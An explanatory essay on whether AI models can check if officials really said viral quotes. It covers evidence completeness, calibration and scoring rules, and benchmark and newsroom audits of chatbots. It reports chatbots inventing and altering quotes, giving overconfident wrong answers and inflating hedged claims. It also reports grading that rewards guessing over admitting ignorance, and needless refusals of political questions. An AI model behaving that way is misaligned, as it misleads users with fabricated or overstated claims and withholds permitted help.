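An assistant can say that an official didn't make a statement on a particular occasion if the statement is missing from a complete record of that occasion. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Absence Is Evidence* that a missing item justifies "no" only if the evidence is complete and covers everything the question asks about. They give the example of someone asking whether any paper at a conference, in any track, has a certain phrase in its title. If the phrase isn't in the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. The top 20 search results can't justify that answer, and neither can a complete index of the main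 track alone.

With the full transcript of one Talarico interview, an assistant could say that he didn't use a phrase there, but not that he never used it, since politicians repeat their lines at many events. It should also check the transcript for gaps, because a passage marked "[Inaudible]" could contain the phrase. An assistant that looks only at Trump's live Truth Social account can't rule out a deleted post, but the Trump's Truth archive is a nearly complete record of his posts there.

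Min and colleagues tested models from three families on 2,500 pairs of questions that differed only in the coverage of the evidence, and on 533 sets of questions built from real conference proceedings and drug labels. The models often recognised complete evidence without an explicit label, but they also treated partial evidence as complete. Prompt changes that reduced unjustified "no" answers tended to increase needless "unknown" answers, and vice versa. When models had to write down what the question covered, what the evidence covered, and whether the evidence was enough, mistakes most often appeared first in the description of the evidence. An assistant that tells the user "I searched news sites, not a transcript" lets the user check that description.

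Some systems apply the same rule to every claim instead. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that writes out a model's encyclopedic knowledge and checks it, instructs its checking model that absence of evidence is never evidence of absence. This stops the checker from calling a claim false just because a page doesn't mention it. The rule works well enough for the private dinner, but for the televised speech it would make an assistant ignore a search that had cut the chance that the quote was real from 50% to 5%.

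A satirical origin is also strong evidence of fabrication, because it explains how the words came to exist without the official saying them. But the satire account has to have published the line first, as Lead Stories thinks it probably did with Vance's ultimatum. If the line was already circulating, the satirist may have been mocking a real quote.

A denial is harder to weigh because its value depends on how often the official's office would deny a real quote of the same kind. Of the 900 failed searches for private events, 400 were about real quotes and 500 about fakes. If the office denies nine in ten fakes, that is 450 denials. If the remark is embarrassing, the office might also deny six in ten real quotes, or 240, so a denial lowers the chance that the quote is real only from 44% to 35%. If the remark is harmless and the office would deny just one real quote in twenty, the chance falls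 to 4%. These denial rates are made up, but they show why a denial of a scandalous quote should not settle the question. By the same reasoning, an office that confirms an embarrassing quote deserves a lot of trust. Wording also matters, because "that does not reflect the senator's views" is not a denial that she said it.

### Calibration, and why guessing pays

An assistant is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the quotes it calls fake with 90% confidence, about 90% should turn out to be fake. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the common comparison with a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain.

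If half the quotes in a test are fake, an assistant that answers "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it never distinguishes real quotes from fake ones. The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell the cases apart. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that an answer is right and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 95% confidence scores 0.0025 if right and 0.9025 if wrong, while an answer given with 50% confidence scores 0.25 either way.

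An assistant can't improve its expected Brier score, where lower is better, by exaggerating its confidence. If its true chance of being right is q and it states s, its expected score is q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s². The slope of that expression with respect to s is 2(s − q), so the score is lowest when s equals q.

Most tests of language models use a simpler scheme, with one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a major reason why models make things up. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0, so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that says "I don't know". Developers who optimise for these tests will therefore favour the model that guesses. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined,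 nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit, possibly less than it would give a passable answer containing made-up facts.

The same grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing. Developers also train models in other ways, so the argument doesn't show how much of any particular product's behaviour comes from this incentive.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question's instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's confidence is c, its expected score for answering is c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. The penalty for a mistake is 3 points when t = 0.75 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points when t = 0.9.

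The table applies the rule to answering "fake" after a failed search, starting from p = 0.5. "I don't know" scores 0 in every column.

| Where the official supposedly spoke | Chance that "fake" is right | No penalty | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Televised speech (r = 0.95) | 95% | +0.95 | +0.81 | +0.52 |
| Rally that several people filmed (r = 0.8) | 83% | +0.83 | +0.33 | −0.67 |
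| Private event (r = 0.2) | 56% | +0.56 | −0.78 | −3.44 |

If mistakes carry no penalty, the assistant should answer "fake" all three times. With t = 0.9, it should do so only for the televised speech. For the rally, the right answer depends on how serious a mistake is, and reasonable people could judge that differently. The rule also applies the same penalty to every mistake, although wrongly calling a real quote fake and wrongly confirming an invented one hurt different people. A designer who thinks one of these mistakes is worse could set a higher threshold for the verdict that risks it.

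The threshold leaves room for answers between "fake" and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe the ideal as the most useful response in which the model is at least t confident. For the rally, that might be "none of the three recordings I found contains this line", which is a narrower claim than "fake" and much less likely to be wrong.

### What stated confidence is worth

All of this requires a model whose stated confidence tracks its accuracy. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked four models 200 questions and had them state how confident they were. Half the questions had answers, and the other half invited fabrication, for example by asking about people who don't exist. Stated confidence was highest on plausible inventions, such as a conference talk that never took place, which closely resembles a speech that a politician never gave.

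AUC is the chance that a model stated more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence stated at random would score 0.5. The four models scored between 0.28 and 0.36, so given one right and one wrong answer, a user who trusted the more confident one would have been wrong about two times in three.

The models were small, open ones with 4 to 8 billion weights, and stronger models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and computed their Brier scores, where lower is better. A model that guessed at random among four options and reported 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than random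 guessing with 25% confidence. The worst score, 0.367, came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, so recent models do not always score well.

The two results are compatible. In ConfidenceBench, the correct answer was always among the options, and a model that knew nothing could default to 25%. For Mason and Anand's questions, the only correct response was often to say that there was no answer, which is also true of a question like "Why did the vice president issue this ultimatum?" Their test is more like checking quotes, but ConfidenceBench used models closer to those people use now. A test of strong models on invented quotes would be more informative than either.

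Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested models on a narrower skill, judging whether a text was faithful to its source, which resembles checking whether a citation supports a claim. A prompt that warned the model about overconfidence and made it argue both sides before judging cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's average calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%. Newer flagship models kept their accuracy under such prompts, while older ones lost some. But these models had the source in front of them, and an assistant whose search finds nothing also has to judge whether it has looked in enough places.

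Searching can make that judgement worse. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Qwen model with and without web search on questions that it got wrong every time. On one set of questions, its average confidence in those wrong answers was 88% from memory, 90% with search, and 95% after training to use search. Search still helped overall, as accuracy on the full set rose from 15.5% to 43.1%. The paper attributes the extra confidence to noise in search results. A search engine nearly always returns something, and a model can mistake loosely related results for an answer. Running code had the opposite effect on mathematics problems, perhaps because a program gives a definite result.

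Models can also notice a gap and ignore it. In an experiment from *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a Qwen model was told that a field marked as not supplied was unknown and that it could make one call to look it up. The model wrote that the missing value could change the answer, then gave a definite answer without making the call.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it appears as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was near zero when they came from the user and as high as 60% when they came from the assistant. As an easy precaution, an assistant could draft its verdict and then review the draft as somebody else's claim. Developers can also reward calibration directly during training, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does.

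A model can remove well-founded doubt when it rewrites a source. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models paraphrase or rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then used another model to compare how certain the two versions sounded. Up to 75% of the outputs differed in certainty from the original. Most models made a sentence more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made it less certain. The effect can grow with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five.

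Larger models still changed the certainty of claims when they rewrote scientific findings as news. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 56% of sentences and GPT-5.4 in 46%, although GPT-5.4 weakened claims more often than it strengthened them. Instructions to preserve meaning, invent nothing and keep the original certainty lowered the average rate for this task from 64% to 42%. These figures are rough because people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. The study also did not test rewrites of political fact checks.

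Lead Stories called a satire account the likely origin of Vance's ultimatum. An assistant that summarises the page and then writes an answer from its summary could drop the word "likely" at either step. Quoting the fact-checker's conclusion word for word would avoid this.

### Verdict, bounded answer, abstention or refusal

Suppose a user asks whether a senator insulted farmers in a speech last Tuesday, and the assistant finds no record of it. It could give a verdict: "No, she didn't say that." It could give a bounded answer, which claims only what the evidence covers: "The full transcript of Tuesday's speech doesn't contain those words. I can't rule out that she said them somewhere else." It could abstain: "I found no transcript or recording of the speech, so I can't tell." Or it could refuse: "I don't answer questions about politicians."

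A verdict, a bounded answer and an abstention can each be honest in the right circumstances. A verdict needs something like a complete record of every place where the words could have appeared, or a traced origin. A bounded answer will often be best, because the assistant can nearly always describe what it checked. Abstention fits when the record that matters is missing. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) points out that a claim can be true or false even when the available evidence is too thin to settle it, so abstaining doesn't imply that the quote is half true.

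Models seem to abstain too rarely. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that models typically chose "not enough information" for fewer than 10% of political claims. The search had found the relevant fact check for 97% of the claims, so the low rate alone is weak evidence, but the models also often failed to abstain when the search had missed it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports similar evidence from the second AVeriTeC shared task, a competition for automated fact-checking systems, in which no system scored above 0.1 on claims whose evidence was insufficient or conflicting.

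These weaknesses are a serious reason to refuse political questions altogether. A wrong answer the day before an election may reach many voters, and no correction can reach them all in time. Evidence is also thinnest then, because a newly invented quote might not have been fact-checked yet. A company that wants people of every party to trust its assistant also has to worry about looking biased. If 70 of the 100 most popular fake quotes in some month target one party, a perfectly accurate assistant will defend that party far more often than the other. Many users will see this as favouritism, and refusing to answer avoids that accusation.

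When an assistant refuses to check a quote, the quote still circulates and the user has no help in judging it. This favours whoever made the fake or, if the quote is real, an official who would like people to doubt it. A blanket refusal treats a televised speech with a full transcript the same as a rumour from a private dinner. Whether an official said certain words is a question about the record, which an assistant can answer without taking a position on her politics. Refusing can also look partisan, especially if the assistant refuses for some politicians and not others, or starts refusing after an awkward answer, as happened with America.gov.

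The case for checking a quote is stronger than the case for refusing, as long as the assistant can search. The danger near elections is a reason to require stronger evidence before giving a verdict and to link to the recording. An assistant can guard against bias by applying the same standard to every party and showing its evidence each time. If it has no search tool, it should say so and tell the user where to look. Journalists have measured how often assistants refuse by auditing them.

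Hedging often misleads. "There is no conclusive evidence that Vance posted this" sounds like an open question, when Lead Stories had checked his account and found no such post. "Reportedly" suggests that an outlet has reported the quote, when there may be no such report. "I couldn't verify this" leaves users unsure whether the assistant searched six archives or none. If every answer carries the same caution, users will learn to skip it, even when it is warranted. Mason and Anand found that phrases such as "I'm not certain" were only a weak sign of fabrication, and a model can learn to produce them without getting better at recognising what it doesn't know.

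When an assistant is unsure about a quote, it should say what evidence is missing. "The clip starts mid-sentence, and I couldn't find the full speech" tells the user what is in doubt and what would resolve it. The assistant should usually avoid exact percentages, because p and r are rough guesses and "44%" would suggest they had been measured. For the televised speech, it can write "This is almost certainly fake, because the words aren't in the full transcript of the broadcast." For the private dinner, it can write "I can't tell. I found no recording or account of the event, and there may not be one."

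## Controlled tests of search and judgement

Researchers can measure how often an assistant finds an existing record and how well it judges what it finds. They fix questions with known answers in advance and count both good and bad replies. Almost none of these tests used politicians' quotes. Most used news reports or claims that fact-checkers had already rated, so the results only partly apply to quotes.

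### Finding a source that exists

In February 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether AI search tools could trace a passage to the article it came from. Its researchers took an excerpt from each of ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave all 200 excerpts to eight tools, for 1,600 queries in total. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. To keep the task easy, they used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results.

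CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published that March, reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94% wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 replies, and never declined to answer. Copilot declined more often than it answered. Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages. Gemini refused to answer queries about excerpts that looked political, even when the publisher allowed Gemini's crawler (the program that collects web pages) to read the site.

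Tracing an excerpt is much like finding where a quote first appeared, so these results suggest that the tools would have done poorly at checking quotes in early 2025. But the researchers ran each query only once, and some publishers blocked some of the tools. Every excerpt was genuine, so the test did not measure how the tools would handle an invented one.

Newer chatbots did far better on a different task a year later. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six of them with web search turned on from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day, they collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services (English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish), and Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 questions per service, for a total of 2,100. Each question had five possible answers and asked for a specific detail, such as a number, a place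 or an exact quote.

Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, with 95.6% of its answers correct. Grok 4 scored 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the questions, which may have helped it slightly, so its 0.6-point lead over Grok 4 is weak evidence that it is more accurate.

Multiple choice makes the task easier, and people who ask about a quote don't supply five options. On 6 April the researchers gave the chatbots one day's questions both with and without options. Accuracy averaged 87% with options and about 71% without. It fell by 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4 and 22 for GPT-4o mini.

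The 71% is a very rough estimate of r, the chance that a search would find a real quote, because a chatbot can guess a detail correctly, or find the right page and misread it. If r were 0.7 and half of the quotes people asked about were real, a quote that a search failed to find would still have a 23% chance of being real. The BBC is prominent and well indexed, so r is probably lower for a speech covered only by a county newspaper.

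Most of the errors came from the search. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39% of them, the chatbot had found nothing relevant or not enough. In another 33%, it had found a page on the right subject that gave different details. One question, for example, was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but the chatbots relied on English sources that gave 10–12%. The chatbot had found the right source and misread it in only 3% of the errors. All three models agreed on the cause of only 55% of the errors, so these shares are approximate, but search problems outnumber misreadings by so much that the ranking is probably correct.

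Users have trouble noticing when an answer comes from a nearby page, because the link works and the page supports the answer. The same mistake can easily happen with quotes from politicians, who repeat themselves, as Talarico did with his "welcome mat" line.

When the researchers turned search off for the questions about the United States and Canada, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. The chatbots still got 51–61% right, well above the 20% expected from random guessing, because their training had covered a lot about the people and events in the news.

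Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89–91% for the other five services. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but their searches often led to English pages, and they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent all their queries from servers in the United States, which may have increased the reliance on English pages. BBC Hindi also covers more local news, which chatbots had difficulty with in every language. An assistant that relies on an English report to check a quote from a Hindi speech has only a translation, not the original words.

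The chatbots that gave links more often were not always more accurate, though six chatbots are too few to establish a pattern. GPT-5 gave at least one link in 98% of its answers and came fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro did so in 85% and came third. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, although every question came from a BBC article, and presumably found the same facts elsewhere. The BBC restricts AI crawlers, so the missing citations may reflect compliance with its rules rather than weak search. A second-hand report is often good enough for a casualty figure, but PolitiFact's rule against second-hand evidence is a better guide for the exact wording of a quote.

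### Questions built on a false premise

People who ask about a fake quote often assume that it is real. To test how chatbots handle such assumptions, Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in each of 100 questions based on four days of US and Canadian news. They also added a sixth answer option, "Insufficient information to answer."

One question asked what percentage of Project 2025's policies the White House had started or completed, "according to the Heritage Foundation". (Project 2025 is a conservative plan for government that Heritage organised.) The BBC article gave a figure of 53% but credited it to the Center for Progressive Reform, so a chatbot that chose 53% confirmed a misattribution. Another question, about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, asked who the six survivors were and offered a description the article used for the nine victims.

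The researchers tested four chatbots, leaving out GPT-4o mini because it was weaker and Gemini 3 Flash because it had generated the questions. The four had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same four days, but scored between 19% and 70% on questions containing false premises. The researchers also read each chatbot's reasoning to see whether it had flagged or corrected the false premise.

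| Chatbot | False premises spotted, out of 100 | Final answers right, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80 | about 55 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78 | 46 |
| Grok 4 | 59 | 70 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 19 |

GPT-5's score was barely above the 17% expected from random guessing. Claude flagged 78 false premises but got only 46 answers right, so on at least 32 questions it flagged the false premise and still gave a wrong answer. Grok gave the right answer on at least 11 questions without flagging the false premise.

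Spotting a false premise and recovering the right answer are separate skills. To spot the false premise, a chatbot has to treat part of the question as a claim and compare it with the evidence. To recover the right answer, it has to find out what really happened, or conclude that it can't, and change its final answer accordingly. A chatbot can get the right facts from a good search without ever noticing the conflict, or it can notice the conflict, find nothing to replace the false claim, and fall back on the option that best fits the question.

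The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between the two skills. The paper describes a correct response as either rejecting the premise or recovering the facts, but the caption to its results equates a correct final answer with abstaining. A chatbot that explained that the 53% came from the Center for Progressive Reform, then chose 53%, would be marked wrong even though it had told the user everything that mattered. In conversation, where there are no options to choose from, that explanation would be a good answer.

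When a quote is fake, spotting the false premise matters more than tracing the source. If someone asks why Vance issued an ultimatum over a hijab mandate, the most important thing to tell them is that there is no sign he issued one. It also helps to trace the line to a satire account. An assistant that ignores the false premise and discusses El-Sayed's actual swearing-in might say nothing untrue, but the user would still believe Vance issued the ultimatum.

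Suzgun and colleagues suggest that chatbots take the user's version of events as given and then search for material that fits it. If so, an assistant asked why a senator said something should first check whether she said it. A search for her reasons will mostly return pages by people who already believe the quote is real.

The test was small, used only English, and relied on errors that a model had designed to be subtle. A more recent test with cruder falsehoods had better results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment conducted in mid-July 2026 with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The researchers took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They asked six chatbots with web access all 30 questions, and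 the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. One question concerned a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, and all six chatbots rejected the premise of "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?"

To count as a debunk, an answer had to correct the story at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never reported it; the source was a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI's warning that it had found no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph.

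The chatbots may have done better here because the propaganda stories had already spread widely, and a search could probably find corrections to some of them. Nobody had debunked the altered facts in Suzgun and colleagues' questions, because the researchers had just invented them. Similarly, a new fake quote will probably not have been debunked on its first day, but a search may find corrections a week later.

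NPR's test included no true stories, so a chatbot that called everything false would have got a perfect score. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) avoids this problem by also scoring answers to questions with true premises. An answer gets the lowest mark if it tells the user that a true premise is false. According to the paper's subtitle, weak premise checking degrades ordinary question answering. A developer could easily cause this by training an assistant to challenge premises without also testing it on true ones.

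### Judging political claims

After finding evidence, an assistant has to decide what it shows. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, the November 2025 study that found models rarely abstain, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The main comparison used 6,137 claims that PolitiFact rated between 2007 and October 2024. Each model had to predict PolitiFact's rating on its six-point scale from True to Pants on Fire, or choose "not enough information".

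The researchers scored the models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each rating, F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that rating with how often it gives the rating when a claim deserves it. Macro F1 is the average of these scores over the six ratings, so a model can't score well by handling only the most common one.

| Model | From memory | With web search | With curated summaries, no web search |
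|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | Not tested | 0.38 |

Models that reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average than comparable standard models. Web search helped the OpenAI models a lot but slightly hurt Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave a link in just 14 of its 6,137 answers. The largest improvement came when the researchers built a database of PolitiFact article summaries and gave the model the six that best matched each claim.

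Those summaries ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The matching one was among the six 98% of the time, so a model usually had only to find it and copy the rating. The score of 0.90 therefore shows that models can use a fact check once they have it, but it is little evidence that they could have reached the same verdict from speeches, statistics and news reports. The results with web search have the same weakness, because GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers. The smallest Llama model struggled even to copy the rating, scoring 0.38.

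PolitiFact's ratings also mostly concern truth, not authenticity. In this experiment, the prompt named the person who had made each statement and asked only whether the statement was accurate. Correctly rating Mike Rogers's statement about El-Sayed, for example, would not show that a model could confirm Rogers made it. A few of PolitiFact's checks concern authenticity. One of the paper's examples is a claim that a video shows Elon Musk calling Oreos "satanic". The study does not score such claims separately, so its results do not show how well the models handled them.

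Finding an existing fact check helps far more than extra reasoning, and this result probably carries over to quotes better than the others. It supports Holan's advice to look for earlier checks first. That advice doesn't help in the first hours after a quote appears, when there are no checks to find, and the researchers did not test breaking news. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so their scores when answering from memory or with web search are out of date.

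*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how models judge claims while evidence is still coming in. The researchers collected 737 news events from November 2025, and people checked 4,392 claims that a model wrote about them. The researchers then gave 22 models evidence from three points in time: three days before the event, the day itself, and three days after. Models could answer "real", "fake" or "ambiguous". In one version of the test, the correct answer depended on what a human expert could have concluded from the evidence so far.

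"Ambiguous" was the correct answer for 84% of the claims when only the earliest evidence was available, and for 34% three days after the event. An assistant that always abstained would look excellent at first and poor a week later. Xu and colleagues found that the more capable models recognised many early claims as impossible to verify. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model, had the best overall score, at 72.4%. An assistant asked about a viral quote might rightly say "I can't tell yet" on Monday and "this is fake" on Thursday, and it should tell Monday's user that the answer may change.

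### Suspicion and discrimination

A model that has seen no record of an event may assume it didn't happen. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, found strong signs of this in a study of whether fake news articles can mislead AI forecasting systems. They assembled 195 sets of five passages, each with one fabricated article and four genuine pieces of 2026 news. They showed four models each passage on its own, with the date, and asked whether it was fabricated. The models could not search, and the news was too recent for them to know from training.

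The models called 92–100% of the fabricated articles fake, but they also called 20–68% of the genuine passages fake. The last two columns of the table show how many of each model's "fake" verdicts would be wrong if users submitted real and fabricated items in different proportions.

| Model | Fabricated articles called fake | Genuine passages called fake | Wrong "fake" verdicts if half the items are real | Wrong "fake" verdicts if 90% are real |
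|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% | 18% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% | 29% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% | 35% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% | 41% | 86% |

A detector that labels everything fake will catch every fake, so a test must also measure how often it labels genuine items fake. Claude Sonnet 5 was only about 1.5 times as likely to call a passage fake when it was fabricated as when it was genuine, so its "fake" verdict was weak evidence. GLM-5.3 Flash was nearly five times as likely, although it missed some of the fakes. Of the four models, it gave the most reliable "fake" verdicts, but it would have come last on a test with only fabricated articles.

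A verdict of "genuine" was rarer but more informative. Three of the models never called a fabricated article genuine, so every passage they accepted was real. This might not hold for other kinds of fake, because a single model had written all the fabricated articles. Zhang and Stadie also report that a genuine article with one edited figure got past a filter that relied on the same question. An altered quote is a fake of that kind, since most of the text around it is real.

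The models could rank the passages by how suspicious they looked, but they could not judge how suspicious a passage had to be to count as fabricated. When Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of the five was fabricated, they picked the right one 94% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Someone with a single screenshot can't give them that hint. An assistant could perhaps compare a doubtful quote with several authentic ones from the same official, but this would probably also flag real quotes that were out of character.

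These results are discouraging for surprising but real quotes. The models labeled nearly half of the genuine passages fake on average, even though those passages were published news. They would probably do worse on a strange remark such as Senator Cruz's slip about pedophiles, at least if it came after their knowledge cutoff and they could not search. This is a guess, because the experiment did not use quotes. But an assistant that doubts a quote only because it sounds wrong should treat that doubt as a reason to search and leave it out of the verdict.

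Searching does not fully solve the problem, because a model can read a failed search as confirmation of what it already suspected. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes two videos that illustrate this. One claimed that an asteroid had hit the moon. The system found no credible reports of it and correctly called the video fake. The other showed a real construction accident in which a steel bar had impaled someone. A model called this "highly improbable", the searches failed, and the system wrongly called the video fake. The system reasoned the same way both times, but the failed search was strong evidence only against the asteroid strike, which would have been news everywhere. An accident on a building site might appear only in a local paper in another language.

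Zhang and Stadie also found that models that are suspicious of a fake when asked about it may hardly question it otherwise. When they placed a fabricated article among a model's sources and asked for a forecast, the model gave the invented event as its reason in 95% of cases and questioned whether the event was real in only 6%. Another model counted these cases, and one of the researchers checked a sample. People who see a viral quote may ask what it means for a bill or how the other party responded, without asking whether it is real. The assistant then has to decide for itself to check the quote.

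### Tests that use quotes

No published test from 2026 appears to give assistants a mix of real and fake quotes from officials and count both the fakes they accept and the real quotes they reject. Journalists have counted misquotations in chatbots' own answers, which is a different problem. Some tests include an official's words among many other items. In its August 2025 audit, for example, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether the speaker of Moldova's parliament, Igor Grosu, had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". According to Euronews (2025), NewsGuard traced the claim to a fabricated news report with AI-generated audio of Grosu's voice.

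The closest thing to a dedicated test of quotes measures memory. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to attribute real quotes without web search and with extended reasoning off or at its lowest setting. They built two sets of nearly 8,000 quotes each, using the number of Google results for each author's name to balance fame across racial and gender groups. GPT-5.1 named the right author for 27% of the quotes in one set and 23% in the other. Claude 4.6 Sonnet did about as well, and several models scored below 10%.

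The models did better with famous authors, so an assistant working from memory is probably least useful for local officials. Even when fame was balanced across groups, the two strongest models were about 10 points more accurate for white men than for any other group. If the same gap exists for politicians, such an assistant would more often fail to recognise a real quote from a Black congresswoman than one from an equally famous white congressman.

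Berman and colleagues then gave each model five quotes with their authors, including the quote in question, and asked it to summarise the context in which that quote was written. On the set balanced by race and gender, GPT-5.1 failed to name the right author only about 4% of the time, although some weaker models failed in more than 20% of cases for some groups. Real searches don't always find the right source, but the result suggests that a strong model will usually credit a quote correctly once it has the right page. All the quotes were real and nobody suggested a wrong author, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would accept a wrong name from a user who asks, "Did Vance say this?"

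A test by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, comes closer to real use. Since February 2026, its reporters have put neutral questions to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims they were checking, just before publishing each article and again afterwards. They found 39 major errors in the first five months. Grok wrongly said that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had accused the UK of having "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact published its article, Grok corrected this but wrongly added that Mamdani was not the mayor. It also treated an AI-generated video of Keir Starmer as real.

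Grok also made the opposite mistake, wrongly denying that the party Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales. Tests that use only fakes can't detect this kind of error. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. Full Fact does not report how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be converted to an error rate.

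## Journalists' audits of chatbot answers

A journalist who grades answers by hand can catch errors that never appear in a multiple-choice test, such as a quotation with one word changed. Grading by hand is slow, so these audits either use few questions or need many graders.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, audited chatbots with the BBC and published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Audiences had really asked these questions, which included "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?" The broadcasters began each one with a request to use their own material where possible. Journalists graded 2,709 answers on criteria including accuracy, sourcing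 and context. They found at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the user, in 45% of the answers.

### Misquotations

Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quote, 12% had a significant problem with the quote. The rate was 4% for Copilot and 20% for Gemini, which implies roughly 10% for ChatGPT and Perplexity combined. Copilot also quoted people less often, in 28% of its answers compared with Gemini's 43%. This works out to a significant problem with a quote in about 1 in 90 of all Copilot answers and about 1 in 12 of all Gemini answers.

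These errors matter for quote checking too, because an assistant that checks a quote usually has to say what the official's real words were.

EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide for developers, sorts the errors into types that largely match the ones fact-checkers use. One type is the altered quote. When Radio-Canada asked about the trade war, ChatGPT answered that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had called Trump's measures a "stupid trade war". According to Radio-Canada's grader, he had said "It's a very stupid thing to do", and several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, quoting only that one word. ChatGPT probably added the reporters' words "trade war" to the quote.

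Even the grader's version may not be exact. The broadcasters translated their examples into English. At his press conference on 4 March 2025, Trudeau's words in English were "a very dumb thing to do". If a user asks whether he said "stupid trade war", an assistant should answer that he said something close, then quote his words in the language he used.

Perplexity made three errors in one answer when the BBC asked why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike. It quoted the Unite union as calling the council's plans an "assault on wages and working conditions", and it quoted a council spokesperson on measures to support affected staff. The BBC could not find either quote in the cited articles or anywhere else. The third quote, from Unite's general secretary, Sharon Graham, had a real original:

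| | Words attributed to Graham |
|---|---|
| BBC article | "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation" |
| Perplexity | "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation" |

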